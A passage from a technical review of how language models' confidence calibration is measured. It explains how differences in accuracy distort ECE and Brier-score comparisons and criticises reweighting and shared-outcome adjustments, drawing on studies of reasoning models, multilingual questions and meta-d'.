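$$\mathrm{ABS}_m-\bar\gamma = (\mathrm{REL}_m-\mathrm{REL}_{\text{market}})-(\mathrm{RES}_m-\mathrm{RES}_{\text{market}}).$$

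The adjusted score therefore improves on the raw Brier score by removing the effect of the base rate on the uncertainty term, but it still combines reliability and resolution. The model from earlier that states 80% and 20% had a reliability of 0.01, a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of 0.16. On the same questions, a perfectly calibrated model with a resolution of 0.08 would also score 0.16. If the market is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of 0.09, it scores 0.15, so both models score 0.01 worse than the market and a leaderboard would show them tied. Recalibration would bring the first model's score to 0.15, but it couldn't improve the second model's score because that model is already perfectly calibrated.

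Difficulty adjustment doesn't carry over to the reliability term either. Each $\gamma_i$ belongs to a single question, whereas reliability compares a stated probability with how often events happened across a group of questions. Subtracting $\gamma_i$ from the squared errors doesn't change those frequencies. To compare the calibration of two models that answered different questions, an analyst has to use only the questions both answered or weight both models to the same mix of strata.

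## Why does a more accurate model look better calibrated about its own answers?

When a model reports confidence in its own answers, the base rate is its accuracy. A model that gets more answers right will usually have a lower ECE and a lower Brier score, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

### A model that always states the same confidence

Suppose a model attaches the confidence $q$ to every answer and is right with frequency $a$. All its answers fall into one bin, so

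$$\mathrm{ECE} = |a-q|.$$

Each right answer costs $(1-q)^2$ on the Brier score and each wrong one costs $q^2$, which gives

$$\mathrm{BS} = a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2 = q^2+a(1-2q).$$

If $q$ is above one half, $1-2q$ is negative, so the score improves with every extra right answer. Yang and colleagues use this case to show that a difference in accuracy alone can make two models score differently on both measures.

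If two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.33. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 because their stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Murphy's decomposition splits the 0.20 gap in Brier score into uncertainty and reliability, since resolution is zero for both models. Uncertainty, $a(1-a)$, is 0.1275 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, which accounts for 0.1125 of the gap. Reliability, $(q-a)^2$, is 0.0025 for the first and 0.09 for the second, which accounts for the other 0.0875. Removing the uncertainty term would therefore leave almost half of the more accurate model's lead. ECE has no uncertainty term, and here it equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

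Higher accuracy lowers ECE only until accuracy reaches the stated confidence. A third model that always states 90% confidence and is right 98% of the time has a Brier score of only 0.026, but its ECE is 0.08, which is worse than that of the model that is right 85% of the time.

### When confidence carries some information

Yang and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence among their right answers, and the same spread among their wrong answers, but one is right more often. Let $\mu_1$ be the average confidence in right answers and $\mu_0$ the average in wrong ones. If the models are overconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, and ECE is just average confidence minus accuracy, which simplifies to

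$$\mathrm{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1).$$

This falls as $a$ rises. The Brier score also falls, because it is a weighted average of the penalty on right answers and the much larger penalty on confident wrong answers.

Suppose two models state either 95% or 75% confidence in each answer. Both state 95% for three quarters of their right answers and one quarter of their wrong ones, and 75% for the rest. The table compares them with the models that always state 90%.

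| | Always 90%, 85% right | Always 90%, 60% right | Two levels, 85% right | Two levels, 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.035 | 0.260 |
| Brier score | 0.130 | 0.330 | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Reliability | 0.003 | 0.090 | 0.003 | 0.088 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| Uncertainty | 0.128 | 0.240 | 0.128 | 0.240 |
| Skill relative to own accuracy | −2% | −38% | 12% | −12% |
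| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With two levels of confidence, the less accurate model has three times as much resolution because its right and wrong answers are more evenly mixed, but its reliability is nearly thirty times worse. Only AUROC correctly shows that the two models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones equally well.

### How strong the link is in real models

To see how much this matters in practice, Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open models. Three pairs set a small model against a large one from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters. The other five compared the same model doing more or less reasoning before it answered. Each pair answered five sets of questions, from trivia (TriviaQA) to graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The researchers measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for a number, read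 off the probability it gave to "true" when it judged its own answer, and counted how many of ten attempts agreed with the first.

Across the 40 combinations of model pair and question set, the gaps in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45), so a model with a larger lead in accuracy tended to have a larger apparent lead in calibration. The interval is probably too narrow, since the 40 points come from only eight pairs. The correlation also can't show that the arithmetic of base rates is the cause, because it would appear even if more accurate models really were better at predicting their own mistakes.

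The link is even stronger in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 15 models by Brier score and treats the result as a ranking by calibration. Its 200 multiple-choice questions include some that a model can only guess, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. In the published results, accuracy correlates with the Brier score at −0.90 and with ECE at −0.79. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which came last on all three measures, the correlations are about −0.9 and −0.7.

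The benchmark's baseline has the same problem. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75). A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is just as well calibrated but scores 0.24. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, which counts as worse than the guesser. But it was right 67.3% of the time, and stating that figure for every answer would have scored 0.220, so its confidence contained useful information.

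Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie at the top of the ranking at 0.103. Gemini was right more often, 82.7% of the time against Claude's 76.0%, so there was less uncertainty about whether its answers were right to begin with. Skill relative to each model's own accuracy is 44% for Claude and 28% for Gemini.

Still, accuracy doesn't explain every difference in calibration. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting was right 74.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.078, while Claude Opus 4.5 was right 74.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.141. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the slightly less accurate model had the lower ECE. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time with an ECE of 0.123, and Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0% of the time with an ECE of 0.039.

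The most accurate model doesn't always have the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 was right most often, in 94% of cases, but its average confidence was 67%, so it was underconfident by 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap, with 64% confidence and 63% accuracy. Accuracy did explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had a smaller gap than GPT-4o. Their average confidence was almost the same, at 87% and 86%, but Gemini was right 76% of the time and GPT-4o only 25%. Three short texts can't establish how common these patterns are.

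### The hard-easy effect

The arithmetic matters most when accuracy changes but confidence doesn't. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that human confidence changes less than accuracy does, so people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This is called the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. In LifeEval, their test on ages at death, models must guess to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. For the one-year range, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability of being right was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. The probability of being right rose by 82 percentage points between the two ranges, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence rose in a straight line with accuracy between these two results, the two would match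 at about 66%, with overconfidence below that point and underconfidence above it.

Michael and colleagues favour an explanation based on regression to the mean, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less than accuracy does. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. A model recognises which kind a question is three times out of four. It states 80% confidence when a question looks easy and 60% when it looks hard. Both figures match its accuracy on those questions, because some questions that look easy are hard and some that look hard are easy. But its confidence averages 75% on the questions that really are easy, where its accuracy is 90%, and 65% on the hard ones, where its accuracy is 50%.

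This model is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, yet it would look 15 points overconfident on a test of only hard questions. A hard-easy effect therefore doesn't prove poor calibration.

Difficulty is easier to judge in LifeEval, because each question states how close the guess must be, and a one-year range is obviously harder than a 20-year range. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence follows difficulty fully and 1 means that it hardly responds. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and chat models 0.73. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest value, 0.05, and Claude Haiku 3 the highest, 0.996. For most of the chat models, then, stated confidence really was too insensitive to difficulty.

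*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) studied models taking a graduate economics exam. The models could tell which tasks were the very hardest, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their own success.

For a stronger model, more of the questions in any test are easy. If its confidence rises more slowly than its accuracy, the extra right answers first shrink its overconfidence and then make it underconfident. Most of the models that Michael and colleagues tested were underconfident on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on reading passages from the SAT.

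### Confidence that ignores the answer

A model could also follow difficulty perfectly and know nothing about its answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. Every question had a difficulty $d$, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and each answer to it was right with probability $1-d$. They then scored several ways of assigning confidence:

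| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-d$, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 50% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0% or 100% at random, with a $1-d$ chance of 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first method doesn't use the answer, but it does well on all three measures. Its uncertainty is 0.25 and its resolution is 1/12, or about 0.083, which leaves a Brier score of 0.167. All of that resolution comes from differences between questions, because the method assigns equal confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

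A company could use such a method to decide which questions to pass to a human expert, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. However, it would be useless for choosing between two proposed answers, or for noticing that a model had got an easy question wrong.

Some real methods come close to this. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. One of them, P(IK), is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, before there is an answer. It had the best average rank of the ten methods over all the measures in the study. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, its AUROC was 0.82, while stated confidence reached only 0.66. Stated confidence hardly reacted to the answer either. On a scale where ignoring the answer's meaning scores 0 and the simulation's perfect method scores 1, it scored 0.07 on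 PopQA and 0.03 on SciQ. (Pooled over all ten methods, accuracy had no meaningful correlation with any calibration measure. The methods' average ECEs on PopQA ran from 0.05 to 0.61, which may have hidden any effect of accuracy, and several of the methods are fitted to data on which answers were right.)

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) tested the same weakness by having models rate their confidence in answers supplied by the researchers. Models were only 5.6 points more confident in the correct answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. When a model had answered a question wrong, it was about as confident in its own wrong answer as in the correct one.

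If confidence mostly reflects the question, one model's confidence should also predict another model's success. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, before they tried each question, whether they could answer it. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. On general-knowledge questions, Claude 3 Haiku's own judgments, sampled 20 times, predicted its right answers with an AUROC of 0.62, while the average judgment of all the models predicted them with an AUROC of 0.75. For GPT-4o, the figures were closer, at 0.73 and 0.75.

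Averaging over many models removes noise, which gives the group an advantage. A yes or no given before the attempt also can't reflect what a model learns by working on the question. The title therefore claims more than the evidence supports, but the results suggest that a good part of stated confidence is a general sense of what language models find hard.

Some evidence suggests that confidence can reflect more than a question's difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) measured each question's difficulty by how many of three other models had solved it. Among questions of equal difficulty, an estimate based on the model's own past results still separated its right attempts from its wrong ones. The estimate's advantage over stated confidence in ranking attempts was 0.05, compared with 0.08 when difficulty varied. So a model's past results contain information about its particular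 weaknesses that its stated confidence doesn't fully reflect.

### AUROC also rises with accuracy

AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested this with exam questions that translators had put into 16 African languages. Seven models were about half as accurate in these languages as in English. The AUROC of their confidence, taken from the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English. Discarding right English answers at random until the accuracies matched didn't change the gap, as the theory predicts.

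Yet across 287 combinations of model and language, each extra ten points of accuracy went with an AUROC about 0.06 higher. This is probably because confidence ranks answers poorly on hard questions in any language. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was only 0.54. A model that is guessing has little basis for telling which of its guesses are right, and a more accurate model guesses less often. A model can therefore also have a higher AUROC because it finds the questions easier.

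### What the better score is worth to a user

The more accurate model's lower ECE still reflects a real difference. When the first two models state 90% confidence, the first is right 85% of the time and the second 60%, so anyone who acts on that number will be misled far less by the first. ECE describes this correctly for questions like the ones in the test, and Yang and colleagues agree that both ECE and the Brier score are meaningful for a single model on a fixed set of answers.

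Low accuracy also limits how many questions a model can answer at an acceptable error rate. Grimbly calculated that the models, starting with their most confident answers, could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions without exceeding their English error rate. Even a perfect ranking of the same answers would have raised this to only 50.8%, so poor accuracy and poor ranking each caused about half of the shortfall. Recalibration reduced ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer within that error rate barely changed, at 7.5%.

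A lower ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If someone replaces the less accurate model's 90% with 60%, its ECE drops from 0.30 to zero and it overtakes the other model, even though it still gives every answer the same confidence. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports something close to this. After recalibration, the confidence of Jais, an Arabic-English model, was near its overall accuracy on almost every question. Its calibration error was small, but its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.60. The more accurate model's advantage also depends on the test. On harder questions, where it too is right only 60% of the time, its constant 90% would give it an ECE of 0.30.

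Psychologists who study metacognition try to measure self-knowledge relative to ability. As *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains, they compute one number for how well a person performs the task, called $d'$, and another for how well the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, called meta-$d'$. When the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 1, confidence is as informative as one would expect from the evidence behind the answers. A lower ratio means that some of that information has been lost. A model that gets more answers right without raising this ratio has improved at the task but not at judging its own answers. Yang and colleagues instead compare models at equal accuracy, which often reverses the ranking.

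## Can accuracy be held fixed when confidence is compared?

Comparing two models' confidence fairly seems to require that they be equally accurate. Yang and colleagues offer three ways to equalize accuracy. One compares calibration fairly, though on a slightly different task. The other two select or reweight answers according to whether they were right, which can make a perfectly calibrated model score worse than an overconfident one.

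### Three ways to equalize accuracy

The strictest method scores only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, so the two models have the same accuracy on those questions. It kept 78% of the questions in the median comparison and 55% in the worst.

A second method keeps every answer but changes how much each one counts. Suppose model A is right with frequency $a_A$ and model B with a lower frequency $a_B$. Each of A's answers gets the weight

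$$w = \begin{cases} a_B/a_A & \text{if it is right,}\\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Reweighting A's answers brings its weighted accuracy down to B's. If A is right 80% of the time and B 60%, each of A's right answers counts 0.75 and each wrong one counts 2. The analyst then calculates ECE and the Brier score as usual with these weights. If A makes few errors, a handful of answers can dominate the result. In the worst of 120 cases, the effective sample size was 14% of the actual one.

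In the third method, both models rate the same answers. For each question, the researchers pool the two models' answers, and each model assigns every answer in the pool a probability of being right. The base rate is then the same for both models, as it was with the ready-made answers in HaluEval. The drawback is that each model is partly rating answers that came from the other model.

The three methods can disagree. These are the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, with confidence stated as a number:

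| | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.4% | 71.7% |
| ECE, all answers | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| ECE, shared outcomes only | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| ECE, reweighted to 41.4% | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| ECE, same candidate answers | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The large model leads by 0.12 on the raw measure and by 0.10 when both models judge the same answers. The two are almost level on shared outcomes, and the small model leads by 0.07 after reweighting.

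### How often the ranking reverses

Yang and colleagues call it a reversal when the model with the better raw score has the worse score after one of these adjustments. Their eight pairs of models, five question sets and three ways of measuring confidence give 120 combinations. With two scores and three adjustments for each combination, there are 720 comparisons, of which 265 were reversals.

In comparisons of small and large models, the reversal rate ranged from 0% to 53%, depending on the adjustment, the score and the way of measuring confidence. In comparisons of thinking and non-thinking models, it reached 65% when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among repeated attempts and used the same candidate answers for both models. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within ten percentage points of each other. They were common at larger gaps, but didn't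 become steadily more common as the gap grew.

The pattern was the same when answers could earn partial credit. On programming problems scored by the share of tests passed, Qwen2.5-72B's ECE was 0.08 lower than the 7B model's before reweighting and 0.085 higher afterward.

Many of these reversals are uncertain because the gaps are small. At least one adjustment reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 combinations, but the raw gap and an opposite adjusted gap were both clearly different from zero in only 31 of those 86. For the Brier score, the numbers were 84 and 45.

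The published tables also contain scores that don't fit the formula. A squared error can't exceed 1, so lowering the weighted accuracy by nine points can raise a Brier score by at most 0.09. Yet on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B's score with thinking rises from 0.424 to 0.613 when its accuracy is lowered from 36.1% to 26.8%. Perhaps the two scores come from different sets of answers. For the small and large GPT-OSS models, the FreshQA and TriviaQA tables repeat adjusted scores from a different comparison, between each model and itself at lower reasoning effort. The exact reversal rates therefore need checking, though the finding that adjustments often change the winner probably doesn't depend on these entries.

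Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default because it keeps every answer. They recommend shared outcomes as a check and the candidate method as a diagnostic. As support, they note that in 79% of cases reweighting and shared outcomes agreed on whether the ranking reversed. Two unrelated methods with the same reversal rates would agree in about half. But this agreement is reassuring only if the two methods don't share a fault.

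### A perfectly calibrated model fails the reweighted test

Suppose model G states 90% on half of its answers and 70% on the other half, and is right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0. Now reweight 100 of its answers to an accuracy of 60%:

| Stated confidence | Right answers, weighted | Wrong answers, weighted | Weighted accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 × 0.75 = 33.75 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 77% | 0.13 |
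| 70% | 35 × 0.75 = 26.25 | 15 × 2 = 30 | 47% | 0.23 |

The two groups now carry 43.75% and 56.25% of the weight, so ECE is 0.19. Nothing was wrong with G's confidence, but the weights changed how often its answers were right without changing its stated confidence.

Bayes' rule shows what the numbers should have become. For a calibrated model with accuracy $a$, the odds that an answer with stated confidence $c$ is right are

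$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{P(c\mid\text{right})}{P(c\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

Reweighting to a target accuracy $t$ leaves the last fraction alone and replaces $a/(1-a)$ with $t/(1-t)$. The correct confidence $c'$ on the reweighted answers therefore satisfies

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{t/(1-t)}{a/(1-a)}.$$

For G, the overall odds fall from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 0.375. Multiplying by this factor turns odds of 9 into 3.375, or 77%, and odds of 2.33 into 0.875, or 47%. These equal the weighted accuracies in the table, so ECE is 0 again with the corrected odds.

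Without this correction, reweighting measures how confident a model is when it is right and when it is wrong, but not how often it is right at a given confidence. In Murphy and Winkler's terms, reweighting changes the base rate but keeps the distribution of confidence given the outcome. This disturbs calibration, as it did for the model that outputs 80% and 20%.

This can reverse a ranking that was correct. Let model H state 70% for every answer and be right 60% of the time.

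| | G: ECE | H: ECE | G: Brier score | H: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each at its own accuracy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.250 |
| Both at 60% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.255 | 0.250 |
| Both at 80% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.170 |

At 60% accuracy, H scores better on both measures, although it is overconfident by ten points and its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If the analyst instead raises H to G's accuracy, G scores better on both. Yang and colleagues always lower the more accurate model's accuracy, so a calibrated model looks overconfident when it is the more accurate of the two.

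The weights also make the Brier score improper. If G estimates that an answer has a 90% chance of being right, and its wrong answers count 2 and its right ones 0.75, it gets the best expected score by stating 77%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in forecasts of extreme events. In its simulation, one forecaster knows the current average of a fluctuating quantity and states it, while an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every such forecast. The mean squared error is 0.67 for the first forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

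Reweighting is still useful for comparing the confidence that models attach to right answers and to wrong ones. Two models in the previous section always state 90%, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Reweighted to 60% accuracy, both have an ECE of 0.30, which correctly shows that they match in their confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. With corrected odds, the first model's ECE is 0.10 and the second's is still 0.30. This difference is also correct, because the first model's stated 90% is closer to its actual accuracy.

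(In fact the odds correction changes little of substance. It shifts the stated and the observed log-odds in each group by the same amount, so the gap between them, measured in log-odds, stays as it was.)

Yang and colleagues state that their weights assume confidence given correctness stays comparable when accuracy shifts. If a strong model kept the same spread of confidence on harder questions, it would become overconfident there, and the reweighted ECE would predict by how much. That may roughly describe the chat models in LifeEval, whose confidence hardly responded to difficulty, but not the reasoning models, whose confidence did.

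### Shared outcomes have the same fault

Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong also selects answers by whether they were right. Suppose one model always states 80% and gets 80 of 100 questions right. Another always states 75% and gets 60 right, all of them among the first model's 80. Over all 100 questions, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 15 points.

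The method keeps the 60 questions that both models got right and the 20 that both got wrong, so each model's accuracy is 75%. The second model now looks perfectly calibrated, and the first looks overconfident by five points. This is because the method drops 20 questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which removes right answers from the first model's results and wrong answers from the second's.

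The selection multiplied the first model's odds of a correct answer by 0.75 (from 4 to 3) and the second's by 2 (from 1.5 to 3). The ratio of these factors is 0.375, the same factor by which reweighting multiplies a model's odds when it lowers accuracy from 80% to 60%. This ratio is the same however much the two models' errors overlap. Selecting on shared outcomes therefore shifts the first model's odds relative to the second's in the same direction as reweighting does. It's unsurprising that the two methods usually agree, and their agreement doesn't show that the adjusted ranking is right.

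The same caution applies to Yang and colleagues' proposal to treat high confidence on questions that both models got wrong as a possible sign of hidden overconfidence. Model G is perfectly calibrated, yet its average confidence in its wrong answers is 75%. A quarter of its errors come from answers it rated at 90%, and a calibrated model gets a tenth of those wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) both recommend grouping cases by the forecast, as an ordinary reliability diagram does, instead of by the outcome.

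The candidate method avoids this fault because it selects answers for scoring without using the outcomes. A model that judges the pooled answers with calibrated confidence has an ECE of 0, whatever the other model does. The method should have more than the supporting role Yang and colleagues give it if the aim is to compare calibration at a shared base rate. One weakness is that the pool changes with the other model in the comparison, so a model has no single score to put on a leaderboard.

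As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct criticism of the three methods or a defence of them against objections like these.

### Are reasoning models better calibrated?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with counterparts that don't. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC.

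Accuracy can explain some results of this kind. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, report that on AIME, a mathematics competition, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on long chains of reasoning was right 65.7% of the time, while the ordinary version managed 9.7%. ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240. If both versions were overconfident at every level, average confidence is simply accuracy plus ECE, which makes it about 85% for the ordinary version and 90% for the reasoning one. The reasoning version was more confident, and its lower ECE came entirely from getting more answers right. (AUROC also rose, from 0.70 to 0.81, which a larger share of right answers can't explain by itself.)

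Yoon and colleagues anticipated this objection and included two sets of factual questions, where long reasoning does little to improve accuracy. In five of the 12 comparisons on these sets, the reasoning model was less accurate but did better on all three measures. For example, GLM-Z1 answered 57% of the questions in one set correctly and its counterpart answered 64%, but GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). Lower accuracy raises ECE for overconfident models, so accuracy can't have produced these results.

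Their best evidence comes from editing one model's reasoning. They removed the detours, alternatives and second thoughts from the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, left the steps that led to its answer, and asked for an answer and a confidence again. Accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed, from 72.7% to 73.1%, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73. In the reverse experiment, they showed GLM-4, an ordinary model, three examples of reasoning that included such detours and second thoughts. Its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%, but its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Accuracy stayed nearly constant in these experiments without selecting questions by which models got them right, so the adjustments of Yang and colleagues aren't needed.

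In all three exceptions among the 36, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The ordinary models mostly gave 95% confidence, but dropped to 85% when the answer they had worked out wasn't among the options. Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned, which seems too harsh, since a missing answer is a good reason for doubt. The result does show that a model can rank its answers well with only two levels of confidence, even if both are too high.

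Other results are less favourable to reasoning models. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Zeng and colleagues found an ECE of 0.702 for the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B and 0.623 for the ordinary one. But they scored only the questions each model attempted. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, the ordinary version declined 2,492 questions and the reasoning version 76, so the two ECEs describe different sets of questions. The reasoning version's low rate of declining is arguably more worrying than its higher ECE. Xia and colleagues saw only minor differences between the two kinds of model on short factual questions. In *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions about videos, thinking raised one model's rate of declining by 4 to 13 percentage points and made another model worse.

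Two studies also conflict on a point unrelated to accuracy control. Yoon and colleagues found Qwen3-32B much better calibrated on TriviaQA with thinking switched on. In the raw results of Yang and colleagues, for the same model and question set, ECE is worse with thinking (0.289) than without it (0.251). The two teams elicited confidence differently. In the first study, the model gave its confidence in the same response as its answer, after reasoning about the question and then about its own certainty. In the second, the researchers showed the model its finished response in a separate prompt and asked for a number. If this difference caused the conflict, the benefit of reasoning may depend on producing the confidence as part of that reasoning, and anyone who claims that reasoning models are better calibrated needs to specify how the confidence was obtained.

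### Matching questions on difficulty instead

Comparing languages raises the same problem as comparing models. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared calibration across more than 100 languages without adjusting for accuracy. On one of their two question sets, LLaMA3 had an average ECE of 0.231 outside English and 0.046 in English, but its accuracy also differed, at 41% and 61% respectively.

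Grimbly, whose study of 16 African languages found an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.82 in English, tried to separate the two. Grimbly scored the difficulty of each English question by the share of up to 5,226 other models that had answered it wrong. These scores allowed two kinds of adjustment.

The first method lowers English accuracy to match accuracy in the African languages by selecting or weighting questions by their difficulty, not by whether the model answered them correctly. One version starts with the hardest English questions and adds easier ones until the accuracies match. Another keeps every question and gives the harder ones more weight. With this weighting, the AUROC gap shrank from 0.216 to 0.001 (95% interval from 0.048 in favour of English to 0.057 in favour of the African languages).

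The second adjustment divides the questions into ten groups by their difficulty in English, calculates AUROC in each group for both languages, and averages the AUROCs across groups. Between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on which models the difficulty scores came from and how the groups were weighted.

On all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower when compared with ECE on only the hardest English questions. The gap reversed because the models got many of those English questions wrong with high confidence.

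We can't tell from these data whether a model's confidence is really worse in the African languages. The models were still less accurate in those languages within almost every difficulty group, and the gap in AUROC closely followed the gap in accuracy across models and groups (a correlation of 0.86). The difficulty scores also transfer badly, since accuracy in English and accuracy in the African languages on the same question correlate at only 0.35. A question that is easy in English may be hard in Wolof because the model can barely process the Wolof text. Grimbly concludes that a comparison at matched accuracy can hide a real gap if nothing else is reported, and recommends publishing the raw gap next to one adjusted for difficulty.

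The study also happens to test the assumption behind the outcome weights, which is that the distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers stay the same as accuracy falls. If that were true, AUROC would stay the same too. But AUROC fell on the harder English questions, and stayed the same only when Grimbly discarded right answers at random, which has the same effect as the weights. At least for these models and multiple-choice questions, the weights describe a harder test that is unlike any real set of harder questions.

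Matching on difficulty isn't neutral either, because a calibrated model that recognizes hard questions imperfectly looks overconfident on them. But that is a limitation of the model, since one that recognized difficulty perfectly would be calibrated in every difficulty group. With outcome weights, which depend on whether each answer was right, no model can be calibrated on both the original and the reweighted answers unless it is always certain.

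### What AUROC and meta-d′ hold fixed

The methods differ in what they make equal for the two models, and in whether a calibrated model can get a perfect result:

| Method | What is equal for both models | ECE of a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The questions | 0 |
| Shared outcomes | The questions, and which answers are right | Usually above 0 |
| Outcome weights | The share of right answers | Above 0 for the reweighted model |
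| Outcome weights with corrected odds | The share of right answers | 0 |
| Same candidates | The answers being judged | 0 |
| Difficulty matching | Difficulty for other models | 0 only if confidence fully reflects difficulty |

AUROC and meta-d′ don't belong in the last column because neither measures calibration. AUROC doesn't change with the proportions of right and wrong answers, so model G's AUROC is 0.66 before and after reweighting. But AUROC doesn't control for the model's ability, which limits how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones.

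Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, makes this limit precise for tasks with two possible answers. Each case produces some internal evidence $x$, drawn from one of two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The observer gives one answer if $x$ is above a cutoff and the other if it is below. The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity $d'$, which one can estimate from the answers alone:

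$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the task is to spot missing words, the hit rate is how often the observer says "missing" when a word is missing, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says so when none is.

An ideal observer is more confident the further $x$ lies from the cutoff. When the cutoff is halfway between the averages and both cases are equally common, one with $d'=1$ is right 69% of the time, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With $d'=3$, it is right 93% of the time and the AUROC is 0.90. Both observers use all their evidence, so the difference in AUROC comes only from ability at the task.

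Meta-$d'$ removes this effect. It is the value of $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the real $d'$ gives the ratio from the previous section, which is 1 for both ideal observers.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. The ratio ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model lost some of the available information. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC correlated at 0.9 with $d'$. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks but the ratio did not differ significantly, which suggests that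 the tasks differed in difficulty while the models' self-knowledge stayed much the same. In one case the two measures produced opposite rankings, with Mistral having a higher ratio but a lower AUROC on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task.

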